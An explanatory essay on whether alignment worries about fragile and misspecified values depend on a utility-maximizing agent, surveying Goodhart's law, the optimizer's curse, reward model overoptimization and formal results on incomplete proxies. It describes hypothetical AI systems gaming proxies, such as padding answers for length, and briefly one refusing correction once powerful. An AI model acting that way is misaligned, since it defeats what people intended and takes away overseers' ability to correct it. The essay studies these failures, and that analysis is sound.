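# Do the Worries About Fragile and Misspecified Values Depend on a Utility Maximizer?

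## The three worries and the kind of agent they were stated for

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial systems do what people want. One of the field's oldest arguments is that a very powerful machine with slightly wrong values would produce a future people would find almost worthless, and that nobody knows how to write the right values down. If so, the error in the values could be enough to cause the damage by itself. Or the damage could depend on how hard the machine optimizes, meaning how far it moves the world away from its ordinary course and toward whatever scores highly, in which case a milder machine with the same flawed values might do little harm.

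The people who framed the argument in the 2000s and 2010s mostly had in mind a machine that has an explicit objective and looks for the plan that scores best on it. Today's most widely used AI systems are language models, which developers build differently. Critics argue that the older worries apply to these systems weakly or not at all.

### One burning building, three worries

The field's standard example is a failed rescue in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). An elderly woman is inside a burning building. Her son uses a wheelchair and cannot go in after her, but he owns an "Outcome Pump", a mindless device that makes some futures more probable and others less. It doesn't take instructions in English, so he uses a photograph to pick out his mother and sets the device to favour futures in which she is far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes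 and hurls her body away from the centre. If he adds a rule against explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each added rule excludes one disaster but leaves others possible, because the son also cares about her health, her state of mind, the family dog and much else, and about how much each counts against the rest.

The Outcome Pump is not an AI, and people later disputed what Yudkowsky meant the story to prove. But other writers soon applied it to AI. *Value is complex and fragile*, a popular introduction, recommends picturing an advanced AI as an Outcome Pump instead of a super-butler. If we replace the pump with an AI system, the story raises three separate worries.

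Suppose the programmers write a much better function than distance. It covers the mother's life, her health, the neighbours and the dog, and leaves out only her state of mind. The mother might then come out alive and uninjured but permanently mad with terror. Value fragility is the claim that a future strongly optimized for slightly different values, such as values with a small omission like this one, would be worth little by the original values. Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* makes this claim about the human future as a whole.

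A different worry is that value specification, also known as value identification, is hard. This is the task of producing an explicit, usable function or procedure that ranks outcomes as people would. It is usually thought hard because of the complexity of value, the claim that human values have no short description. Yudkowsky grants that the full description is finite but denies that it is small. Complexity and fragility can each hold without the other, though they are easy to confuse. The combination of a safe is short but fragile, since one wrong digit keeps the door from opening. A soup recipe can be two pages long without being fragile, since the soup still turns out fine if any one herb is left out.

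Even a perfect function would leave the motivation problem, which is the task of making a system's choices depend on the intended values. A machine might know exactly what the son wants, predict his horror at the explosion, and still choose its plans by distance. It would have value understanding, the ability to predict what people value, but would not act on it. Understanding values is also not enough to specify them. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) distinguishes a system that merely understands human values, which may lie about them or stay silent, from a specified function, which evaluates any outcome and which a programmer could in principle connect to a separate maximizing procedure.

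### The agent that picks the best plan

That maximizing procedure comes from decision theory. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers; an agent that assigns 2 to tea and 1 to coffee prefers tea. Because plans have uncertain results, the agent multiplies the number for each outcome by the probability of that outcome under the plan, and adds up the products. The sum is the plan's expected utility:

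EU(plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × U(outcome)

A coin toss that yields 10 units of utility on heads and nothing on tails has an expected utility of 5. Argmax is the rule of choosing the available option with the highest score.

Now suppose the utility function is the mother's distance from the centre of the building, in metres. Calling the firefighters gives an 80% chance that she ends up 50 metres away and a 20% chance that she never leaves, for an expected utility of 40. Blowing up the gas main gives an even chance of moving her 200 metres or not at all, for an expected utility of 100, so argmax selects the explosion. If the function instead assigns 100 to her survival and 0 to her death, argmax selects the firefighters, because almost nobody survives the explosion. Argmax works correctly in both cases, and only the utility function differs.

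Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation most closely associated with these worries, described their own work in similar terms. In a 2017 talk that *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* quotes at length, Nate Soares of MIRI used the example of the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse orders it to fill a cauldron. Soares said the critical work lay in designing a good process for learning values and in making sure that the "sorta-argmax process" is correctly hooked up to the resulting objective function. These two tasks correspond closely to specification and motivation, and Soares took the argmax itself as given.

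### Why a good measure goes bad

Distance from a burning building is a proxy, a function that stands in for what people value but differs from it somewhere. Exam results are a proxy for learning. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once somebody optimizes it. For example, a school can raise its pupils' marks by drilling them for the exam, even if they know no more than before. The law originated with the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities break down when policymakers try to use them for control.

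*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. In its basic model, the goal G and the proxy M each assign a number to every possible state of the world, and a selector keeps only the states in which M reaches some threshold c. Raising c means optimizing harder. The selector does not have to find the state that maximizes M, so the failures below can begin well short of maximization.

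In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, M = G + noise, so selecting for high M also selects for high noise. If the goal and the noise are independent and follow the same bell curve centered on zero, a state with M = 4 has a G of only 2 on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Taller players tend to be better, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best one. The loss is mild because harder selection still raises the expected value of the goal, though by less than the proxy suggests.

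The extremal variant is more dangerous. Selection pushes the world into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read correctly up to its design limit and too low beyond it, so a forecast of storm damage based on the gauge works on ordinary days and fails in a hurricane. The same is true of the explosion. Up to a few dozen metres, greater distance from the fire does mean greater safety, because people cover that distance on foot or on a firefighter's back, but only something violent can put an elderly woman 200 metres away within seconds. Optimizing harder can therefore undo what milder optimization gained. *Embedded Agency* adds that this variant is harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a causal variant, in which the selector's intervention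 breaks the link between proxy and goal, and an adversarial one, in which another agent exploits the link.

How much harm comes from optimizing a flawed proxy depends partly on how its errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the proxy is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tails of the discrepancy between proxy and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. Long tails make the strong form more likely.

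*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) identified a related effect in decision analysis. Even when every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimated value is likely to be one whose value the chooser overestimated. If three options are each truly worth zero, and each is estimated with an unbiased error whose standard deviation is 1, the highest estimate will average about 0.85. With 30 options the average is about 2, and with 1,000 it is above 3. A careful chooser can correct for this by marking down high estimates in light of prior expectations, which is also the standard cure for regressional Goodhart. But the correction is only as good as the prior and the estimate of the error, and a search through an enormous space of plans will tend to find the places where those are wrong too.

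### How developers make a language model

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm runs a neural network over a vast quantity of text, mostly written by people, and adjusts the network's internal numbers until it predicts the next word or word fragment well. People then compare sample answers from the network, and developers use the comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers as those people would. In reinforcement learning, the first network produces answers, the reward model scores them (in coding and mathematics an automatic check often does so), and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. The scores used in these stages measure how well the network predicts text, how good an answer is, or whether a program passes its tests, but none of them ranks states of the world at large. Nobody writes down how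 much a mother's life counts against a dog's at any stage, and the finished network generates its answer one fragment at a time from probabilities, without using a table of such values.

A reward model is still a proxy, and Goodhart's law applies to it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which informative answers happen to be longer. The reward model may then treat length as a sign of quality, and optimizing against it yields longer answers that are no better. Even without a written utility function, training could also produce something inside the network that works like a goal, though no one specified it, and only evidence about trained models can show how often that happens.

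### What "maximizer" can mean

People on both sides use the word "maximizer" for three different properties, which causes a good deal of the disagreement. Some mean that a system has an explicit objective, an internal function it uses to rank options. A chess program has one, although it examines only a small share of the possible continuations. Others mean that a system searches exhaustively, comparing every option. A computer can do this for noughts and crosses, but nothing could do it for plans in the real world. In the loosest usage, a maximizer is anything whose behaviour an observer can describe as maximizing some function. This condition rules out almost nothing, because a function that assigns 1 to whatever the system actually did and 0 to everything else will always fit, even if the system is a brick lying on the floor.

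The worries depend on these properties to different degrees. Specification is urgent only if somebody has to supply an explicit objective. The optimizer's curse grows with the number of options compared, so it reaches full strength only when the search is close to exhaustive. Describing behaviour as maximizing after the fact supports neither worry, since the description gives no basis for predicting what the system will do next.

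The Outcome Pump itself has an explicit objective but does no searching, which shows how separable these properties are. Its small time machine cancels a future with some set probability, which only shifts the odds. If it cancels heads 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, a fair coin comes up tails by 99 to 1. Suppose that an ordinary rescue was 100,000 times as likely as a gas explosion before the son pressed the button. If the settings let the explosion through 1,000 times as readily as the rescue, the rescue is still likelier by 100 to 1. If they let it through ten million times as readily, the explosion is likelier by 100 to 1, even though the error in the score is the same in both cases.

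### The people in the dispute

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, holds that a superintelligent machine would understand people perfectly well and that the hard part is getting it to want the right things. Soares, his co-author on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has long held that most of the problem is aiming a powerful mind at anything at all, and that choosing the target is a smaller part. Their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger wrote the 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care", whose title became shorthand for the motivation problem.

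Barnett thinks that all three should have grown more optimistic when GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, turned out to judge ordinary outcomes sensibly. He is also less pessimistic than they are in general, and in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* he expects even unaligned AIs to pursue their aims mostly through legal rights and trade. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, traces much of the danger to designs in which an agent searches for the plan that some evaluation rates highest, and argues that an agent can have values without working that way. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), written shortly before he joined the AI developer Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that extreme optimization for long-term goals that are not exactly right leads to a nearly worthless world. But he denies that developers need to build a system with goals of that kind.

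## The original argument that human value is fragile

In January 2009 Yudkowsky published *Value is Fragile*, a short essay that he said relied on most of his earlier blog posts. He argues that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goal system that shapes it has inherited human morals reliably and in detail. He would be glad of a future that doesn't look human, such as a galaxy full of strange beings who trade goods nobody can now imagine, and he expects something like that if things go right. But he thinks this will happen only if whatever steers the future shares the human taste for variety and discovery, and he expects a dull future otherwise.

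He illustrates this with imaginary minds that each have nearly all of human value. One has no sense of boredom, so it replays a single highly optimized experience until the end of time. Another wants the feelings that people most enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has found love or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third makes genuine discoveries but doesn't value conscious experience, so there is nobody to enjoy them, though he isn't sure such a mind is possible.

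Yudkowsky leaves out most of the supporting argument, which he says would take more than a day to summarize. It can be reconstructed from four premises:

1. Human value has many dimensions, such as novelty, conscious experience and contact with reality.
2. For more than one of these dimensions, a future without it is worth almost nothing, however much it has of the others.
3. Some goal system steers the future, and valuable things appear only if that system wants them.
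4. Once a dimension has dropped out of the goal system, nothing puts it back.

### Which premises need a maximizer

The complexity thesis is the claim that value has many dimensions, and it doesn't depend on how an agent chooses. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, supports the thesis with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake. The length of the list matters to fragility mainly because each item is one more thing to leave out.

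The claim that one missing dimension ruins a future also doesn't involve a maximizer, since it only compares finished worlds. It is still a strong claim. Yudkowsky limits it by adding that "not every single blow will shatter all value", but he gives no way to tell which losses are fatal. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* examines a related but weaker claim, that most futures which seem wonderful fall far short of the best one possible. It measures a future's value by the gambles we should accept, with extinction at zero and the best future at 100%. If the wonderful-seeming futures are worth less than half of the best, we should give up a guarantee of one of them for a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction. Forethought concedes that this is not intuitive, but ends up favouring the view. Yudkowsky's premise has a harsher consequence. If a future without novelty is worth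 1% of the best, then a 2% chance of the best future and a 98% chance of extinction would be better than a guarantee of the future without novelty.

Yudkowsky doesn't specify how strong the steering must be, so his claim about it doesn't depend on maximization. He writes that valuable things appear because a goal system that values them "takes action to create them". A gardener takes action to create flowers without maximizing anything. His image of letting go of the steering wheel doesn't include an optimizer, since a car with no driver crashes even if nobody aimed it at the wall.

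However, the future could still contain something even if a goal system doesn't want it. A mind that tolerates repetition has no obvious reason to repeat itself, so there must be some other reason to expect the single replayed experience. Yudkowsky draws that reason from an idea in AI research, the trade-off between exploring new options and exploiting the best one found so far. Here he does refer to maximizers, writing that the vast majority of possible expected utility maximizers would explore only as much as is efficient and spend most of their time exploiting.

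Suppose an agent faces 100 slot machines and needs 100 plays on each to learn which one pays best. Exploration takes 10,000 plays, which is 1% of the total if the agent has a million plays and only 0.001% if it has a billion. After that, it plays only the machine it found to pay best. A human gambler would get bored and leave, because people want some novelty for its own sake. The agent values novelty only as a means to a higher payout, so it stops exploring when more exploration wouldn't increase the payout.

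Yudkowsky restated the argument in a 2011 paper, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. A commenter replied that this kind of boredom would last a very long time, because nearly any ambitious goal calls for expansion through the galaxy, and learning to do that well would take experiments on an enormous scale. This seems right, but it weakens the argument only a little. The agent would keep investigating whatever helped it reach its goal, such as better ways to take planets apart, and this research needn't involve anyone who enjoys it.

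A value missing from the goal system might still survive as a by-product or because it is useful. In the discussion under *On the fragility of values*, a forum post about the same argument, one reader observed that the modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximize it. Similarly, a machine whose only goal was scientific output might leave its scientists free to choose their own problems because that helps their work. A reply to the reader was that by-products are the exception, since industry mass-produces only a few of the possible molecules. Both points are fair, and which one matters more depends on the starting point. If a machine designs a world from nothing and is indifferent to freedom, the world will lack it. If the machine takes over a world where people are already free, it will leave them alone until their freedom interferes with its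 goals. This happens more often the harder the machine optimizes, and formal models of incomplete objectives state exactly when it happens.

The last premise, that nothing restores a lost value, requires lasting control, not maximization. Yudkowsky considers the objection that a very intelligent mind would notice that its utility function was wrong and rewrite it. He answers that the mind would need a standard for judging the function wrong, and that the relevant standard exists only in human brains. If people lose their influence over the future, there will be "nothing left to want to bring it back". Even a mediocre optimizer would satisfy this premise if nobody could ever dislodge it, but a perfect maximizer would not if its owners could switch it off.

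### How the argument acquired its maximizer

Yudkowsky was already reasoning about maximizers before 2009. In an earlier essay, *Fake Utility Functions*, he criticized people who propose that an AI should value complexity and then point out that a parent's love for a child is complex. He argued that a superintelligence looking for the most complex thing would keep searching past parental love for something more complex. The proposal looks attractive only because its author stopped searching at an example that people happen to like.

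The 2011 paper puts the argument in terms of utility functions. It argues that most functions picked at random would lead to a sterile and boring future, because the resulting agent would not share human intuitions about novelty and diversity. This claim is about random values, not slightly wrong ones, so it supports the complexity thesis more directly than the fragility thesis. The abstract of the short conference version, Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), is more hopeful than the paper's reputation might suggest. Yudkowsky calls the problem solvable, though not simply, and recommends "detailed learning of and inheritance from human values" as a starting point.

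In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) make the maximizer part of their definitions. They worry that the word "intelligence" would make readers expect wisdom or modesty, so they replace "superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer", a machine that is very good at achieving its goals in a wide variety of environments. In a footnote, they add that its goal system is "realized by a utility function that encodes value for states of affairs", and they exclude the reinforcement learning agents of the day, which they describe as aiming only at reward.

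Muehlhauser and Helm's central thought experiment is a "Golem Genie", an unstoppable being that will enforce whatever moral theory it receives throughout the universe and never reconsider. Given the theory that only pleasure matters, it would fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each running a loop of the most pleasurable experience possible. A machine told to minimize human suffering would painlessly kill everyone, and one told to satisfy human desires might rewire people to want nothing except to lie on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm attribute these outcomes to the genie's superpower and literalness. Its superpower gives it options that nobody considered when writing the theory, and it takes them because it follows the theory literally.

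Neither property is the same as argmax. The chapter's survey of neuroscience reports that primate brains choose either the option with the highest expected utility or the first option to pass some threshold, depending on the situation. If that is right, people use argmax every day. It does little harm, presumably because an everyday choice, such as what to have for lunch, involves only a few options, none as extreme as rewiring humanity. The genie is dangerous because it applies a similar rule to vastly more options.

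MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) contains the most quoted form of the argument. It argues that a goal system that is 90% right does not deliver 90% of the value, just as dialling nine of the ten digits of Yudkowsky's phone number does not reach someone 90% similar to him. The comparison doesn't involve search or a maximizer, only the fact that a phone number is useless unless every digit is right.

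It is disputed whether values resemble phone numbers. They may be more like map coordinates, where some errors are ruinous and others hardly matter. Changing the fourth decimal place of a latitude by one moves the location about 11 metres, perhaps to the house next door, while changing the tens digit by one moves it about 1,100 kilometres. MIRI itself allows for something similar when it describes the goal as a threshold to be passed rather than a series of 10% improvements, which implies that an imperfect system could be good enough.

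### Three kinds of error

"Slightly wrong values" covers at least three kinds of mistake: the designers might leave out a value, give a value the wrong weight, or get a concept slightly wrong. The argument works better for some of these mistakes than for others.

The argument works best for omissions. *On the fragility of values* gives a toy model in which the right utility function U has a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy, and equals whichever component is lowest. The designers forget autonomy and build a machine that maximizes V, the lowest of the other ninety-nine. The machine doesn't raise autonomy above zero, so U is also zero and the world is terrible. However, this result depends heavily on taking the minimum. If U were the average of the components, a world with ninety-nine at full strength and autonomy at zero would keep 99% of its value. Taking the minimum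 is also odd because, as a commenter noted, it would forbid enormous gains in almost every component if they came with a tiny loss in the lowest one. The model shows how an omission can be disastrous if the second premise is true, but it assumes that premise without giving evidence for it.

Giving a value the wrong weight is different from leaving it out, though the two versions of the boredom example tend to blur the distinction. In the 2009 version, the mind had no boredom at all. In the 2013 version, an alien species had a "much lower" setting for boredom, and MIRI thought it might still spend most of its computing power on one experience replayed with different pixel colours. We can test the effect of a wrong weight with a small model that is generous to the argument. Suppose the value of a future is the square root of the product of novelty and intensity, so that a future lacking either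 one is worthless. A perfect maximizer divides a fixed stock of resources between the two, and the best split is half and half. The table shows what happens if the maximizer gives novelty too little weight.

| Share of resources spent on novelty | Value achieved, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 40% | 98% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 1% | 20% |
| 0% | 0% |

So even with unlimited maximization, and even if losing either value would be fatal, a moderate error in the weights loses very little value here. MIRI's aliens lose a lot only if "much lower" means close to zero. Other ways of combining values give similar results. If the values simply add up and none counts as negative, a maximizer whose weights are all within a factor of 1.1 of the right ones always secures at least 83% of the best attainable total. This is because it overrates its chosen future by at most a factor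 of 1.1 and underrates the best one by at most the same factor, and 1/1.1² is about 0.83.

*Formalizing the fragility of values* illustrates the general point with two cases. Putting a minus sign in front of a correct utility function barely changes its description, but strong optimization then brings about the worst possible outcome. In the other case, value falls off smoothly around an ideal, so a small shift in the target leads to a small loss. If the loss is the square of the distance from the ideal, for example, a target that is off by 0.1 produces a loss of only 0.01. A "slight" error can therefore mean a small change to the text of a definition or a small change to how it ranks outcomes. The fragility argument is convincing when a small textual change alters the ranking drastically, but much less convincing when the ranking hardly changes.

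The strength of optimization matters most when the error is a slightly wrong concept. Muehlhauser and Helm suppose that designers define pleasure as anything that functions as a reward signal, in a brain or in a computer. This definition works well among ordinary options. A machine using it to choose between treatments for hospital patients would rank relief above agony. The definition fails when the options include making trillions of tiny programs that each run their reward signal up to the highest number they can. A machine would do this only if it had the power to build such programs and looked for the highest score. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, and the error could stay hidden through years of good behaviour.

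The same chapter argues that learning from examples would not avoid the problem. Muehlhauser and Helm repeat a story, probably apocryphal, about an army that trained a neural network to recognize tanks in a forest. The photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network learned to recognize shadows instead. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that goal systems must be explicit to be safe. But the story involves no maximizer, so the mistake only left the army with a useless tank detector. It would be catastrophic only if someone connected the mistaken concept to a machine that could remake the world.

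### The right values plus a wrong one

*On the fragility of values* is best known for a result that goes against the fragility argument. Suppose that a machine maximizes the right utility function U plus an unwanted extra, W, which always lies between 0 and 1. Let A be the future that the machine chooses and B the best future according to U. Since the machine preferred A,

U(A) + W(A) ≥ U(B) + W(B)

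Rearranging this shows that the loss U(B) − U(A) is at most W(A) − W(B), which can't exceed 1. Suppose the best future is worth 1,000 units and W is the share of the galaxy covered in paperclips. The future the machine picks may contain some paperclips, but it is still worth at least 999 units.

The machine here is an unrestricted maximizer with the wrong utility function, yet almost nothing is lost, however exhaustive its search. Extreme optimization is therefore not enough to cause a catastrophe; the error must also be of a damaging kind. The post concludes that values are fragile while people are defining them but reasonably robust once a utility function contains them in full.

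The guarantee depends on the limit on W. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* describes an alien who has every human value and also wants to fill the universe with orgasmium, matter arranged to experience nothing but pleasure. He values this far more than everything else he wants. As long as he can't produce orgasmium, he behaves much like anyone else, but with the power of a superintelligence he would give up everything else for it. Suppose W could reach a million while U could never exceed 1,000. The maximizer would then sacrifice all of U to increase W by a tenth of a percent. A complete set of human values therefore doesn't guarantee a good future if another value can outweigh them.

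The argument also starts from a correct and complete U, which designers don't know how to write, so real mistakes may not take the form of a small addition. MIRI makes a similar concession about a different approach, in which designers tell the machine to work out what people would want on reflection instead of giving it a list of good ideas. MIRI thinks two projects that both did this correctly could hope for about equally good results, even if one had researchers who were 20% nicer. Small differences in intention would then matter little, because the procedure would correct for them. Muehlhauser and Helm were less sure, and listed as an open question how well our values would survive an imperfect extrapolation.

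### Learned approximations and machine-made faces

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, used experience with machine learning to question the argument. Human faces are also complicated, and a face without a nose would be badly wrong. Someone listing everything a face needs might well forget something. But image generators trained on photographs produce faces with all the essentials, and the remaining errors are often hard to notice. If a network can learn faces this well without a list, it might learn human values just as well.

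This is a good reply to the worry about omissions. Leaving out boredom is the kind of mistake people make when they write values down one by one, and a system that learns from vast amounts of human behaviour will come across boredom constantly. The reply also fits Yudkowsky's own advice in 2011 to rely on detailed learning.

Defenders of the fragility argument answer that an image generator samples typical faces rather than searching for the image that scores highest as a face. Suppose a network scores images by how face-like they are, and one image in a billion is static that it rates above every real face. If we draw a thousand images at random, the chance of getting one of these is about one in a million. If we use the same network, with the same concept of a face, to search a trillion images for the highest score, we will find about a thousand of these static images, and one of them will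 score highest.

I think the defenders are right about this difference, but it means they have to grant that a learned approximation of human values could be good enough for a system that acts in typical, human-like ways. They then have to argue that the danger comes from a search for extreme scores. Someone who thinks future systems will act more like the generator can accept this whole reply without being very worried about fragility.

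A commenter on *On the fragility of values* made a related objection, which also applies to the phone number. People who try to memorize a long number and write it down in one go often get it wrong, but they seldom do if they write each digit as they hear it and can ask for corrections. On this view, the one-shot method of instilling values is fragile, not value itself, and most children pick up an adequate morality through years of correction. However, correction requires someone who notices the error and can still fix it. That may be realistic for a child or for today's AI systems. Correction would not help with an error that shows up only once a machine has the power to act on it and to refuse the correction.

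### The same argument applied to other people

In his 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks what the fragility argument implies about humans. Other people's values differ slightly from our own, so the argument seems to apply to them too.

Two friends might agree about nearly everything in ordinary life, including hospitals, holidays and how to treat children, even though one thinks that only happiness ultimately matters and the other thinks that happiness is worth little unless it comes from real achievements. This difference rarely comes up, but it would matter if each could remake the universe as they liked. The first might fill it with blissful minds that do nothing, which the second would consider an almost total waste. *Value is Fragile* implies that the second friend should fear the first almost as much as they should fear a machine with no interest in human achievement.

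One possible reply is that the difference wouldn't last. Yudkowsky has proposed that an AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had grown up further together. If the two friends would agree after enough reflection, their present disagreement isn't a difference in the values that count. Nobody knows whether they would. Muehlhauser and Helm, who favour this approach, leave open how far people's values would converge. Fragility makes convergence harder to rely on, because if small differences are fatal, the friends would have to end up agreeing almost exactly.

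Another reply is that no human ever gets to optimize the universe alone. People with different values live under shared laws, bargain with each other and can resist anyone who goes too far, so the friend who cares only about happiness has to settle for something the other can accept. Our neighbours' values are much less frightening when none of them has sole control of the future, but this doesn't show that their values are close enough to ours. An AI with slightly wrong values would also be less dangerous under these conditions, provided that people or other AI systems were still strong enough to hold it to a bargain.

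## What follows when a slightly wrong objective is maximized without limit

Critics of the fragility argument often object that nobody will build a perfect maximizer. If somebody did build one and gave it a slightly wrong objective, whether disaster followed would depend on the kind of error and on what the machine could trade away to raise its score.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) argued in *Of myths and moonshine* that when a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, he wrote, the result may be highly undesirable.

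For example, suppose a driverless taxi's only objective is to minimize journey time. It drives as fast as its engine allows, which makes its passengers less safe. The radio's volume is also missing from the objective, but it doesn't affect journey time, so the taxi has no reason to change it. The taxi might also keep its windows fully shut to reduce drag, an extreme setting that bothers nobody. Russell's "often" and "may" therefore matter, because an omitted variable goes to an extreme only if moving it helps the objective, and the extreme does harm only if people mind it.

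### A limited budget and a missing value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this situation mathematically. A person cares about L attributes of the world, and the person's utility rises with each of them. A robot optimizes a proxy that depends on only J of these attributes, where J is smaller than L. Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall. Every attribute also uses resources, and the total used can't exceed a fixed limit. Once the robot reaches that limit, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

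The robot changes the world gradually, and the model doesn't specify the route it takes. The robot doesn't have to compare all possible states of the world, but its proxy score must eventually get as close as possible to the highest attainable score. In the long run, it therefore scores as well as a perfect maximizer would.

They prove in Theorem 1 that if the robot's changes settle down to a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor in that state. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy score, so the state couldn't have been the final one.

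Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and add that the final state "may not even be suboptimal", since gains in the other attributes might outweigh the loss from a missing attribute at its floor. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss always outweighs the gains. For any level of utility, however low, the set of states that are within the resource constraint and at least that good, ignoring the floors, must be compact. This means that the set includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, continuing to push the world in one direction must eventually lead to states that either violate the resource constraint or are worse than the chosen level.

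If the condition holds, every incomplete proxy can do unlimited damage. For any level of utility, optimizing the proxy completely brings utility to that level or lower if an attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough. If the condition fails, this is not true of at least one incomplete proxy.

Diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the condition in many cases. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the cost of that increase. Suppose that utility and cost are both sums of a separate contribution from each attribute, and that the added cost of a further increase never becomes negligible. The condition then holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and eventually falls towards zero. The robot keeps increasing the attributes its proxy measures long after this has stopped being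 worthwhile, and it does so by giving up other attributes that have become very valuable.

### Four attributes and a hundred units

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to a website's users. Its designers define utility as the sum of four attributes they care about: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The designers find revenue easy to measure and well-being very hard, so their proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. In a simulation, utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. It ended below its starting level for every pair of proxy attributes.

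The paper plots these results without listing totals. The figures below come from a separate calculation, which assumes that no attribute can fall below zero and that the machine perfectly maximizes a weighted sum. The last column shows the utility of the same final states if utility is the product of the four attributes instead of their sum.

| What the machine maximizes | Final levels of the four attributes | Utility if it is the sum | Utility if it is the product |
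|---|---|---|---|
| All four, equally weighted | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 625 |
| All four, one at half weight | 5.5, 5.5, 5.5, 2.8 | 19.4 | 473 |
| Three of the four | 5.8, 5.8, 5.8, 0 | 17.3 | 0 |
| Two of the four | 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 0 |

If utility is the sum of the attributes, a machine that ignores half of what people care about still achieves 71% of the best possible total, and a machine with one weight wrong by a factor of two achieves 97%. If utility is the product, leaving out a single attribute destroys all the value. The machine uses argmax in every row and reaches the same final states under both utility functions. The difference in value comes from whether the attributes are complements, meaning that each is worth little without the others, like a left shoe without the right one. The fragility argument assumes that they are complements when it claims that a future without novelty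 or conscious experience is worth almost nothing.

Diminishing returns explain the losses under the sum. Raising revenue from 7 to 8 uses 15 of the budget's 100 units, because 64 − 49 = 15, while raising well-being from 0 to 1 uses only one. The machine doesn't make this trade because well-being isn't in its proxy. If the budget instead limited the plain sum of the attributes to 20, every unit of any attribute would use the same amount of it. Maximizing revenue and engagement quality would still drive the other two attributes to zero, but the total would be 20, so nothing would be lost.

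The loss also depends on how far the things we value can fall. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) supposes that we care about the sum of happiness x and beauty y, that neither can fall below zero, and that resources limit them by 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best total is about 6.6, with equal amounts of each. A machine that maximizes happiness alone reduces beauty to zero, for a total of about 4.25. Now suppose that beauty could fall to −10, since the world can be ugly as well as plain. The machine would reduce beauty to −10 to gain less than a tenth of a unit of happiness, and the total would be about −5.7.

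Even when the maximized objective omits an attribute, the outcome also depends on how much the values complement each other, how quickly returns diminish and how low the neglected attribute can fall. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly concludes that stronger optimization of a proxy doesn't always reduce performance on the target, because the effect depends on the measure, the feasible choices and the environment.

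### What the model leaves out

Neth argues that the compactness condition is a poor test of whether a proxy will fail, partly because it can hold even when maximizing the proxy does no harm. His example of happiness and beauty satisfies the condition, but if the world starts with 2 units of each, maximizing happiness alone raises the total slightly, from 4 to 4.25. If it starts with 3 of each, the same policy makes things worse. The condition guarantees harm only when the floors are low enough, and in the real world they may not be.

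The condition is also too strong, because no utility function with a lower bound can satisfy it. Suppose we rescale the total of happiness and beauty to lie between 0 and 1, keeping every state in the same order. The machine ends in the same corner, and we still prefer the same states to it. But utility now has a lower bound, so the condition isn't met. The unlimited damage in Theorem 2 therefore depends on the scale used for utility, even though the machine's failure doesn't.

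Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today and any feasible world with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today's. Under this condition, Theorem 1 implies that complete optimization of the proxy eventually leaves us worse off than doing nothing. Neth's example is a university department that maximizes its number of publications. The department might reasonably accept slightly less significant papers in exchange for more of them, but no number of papers would make up for having no significant ones. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states. It is also easier to check in real cases, because it depends on whether the neglected attribute is indispensable rather than on whether utility has a lower bound.

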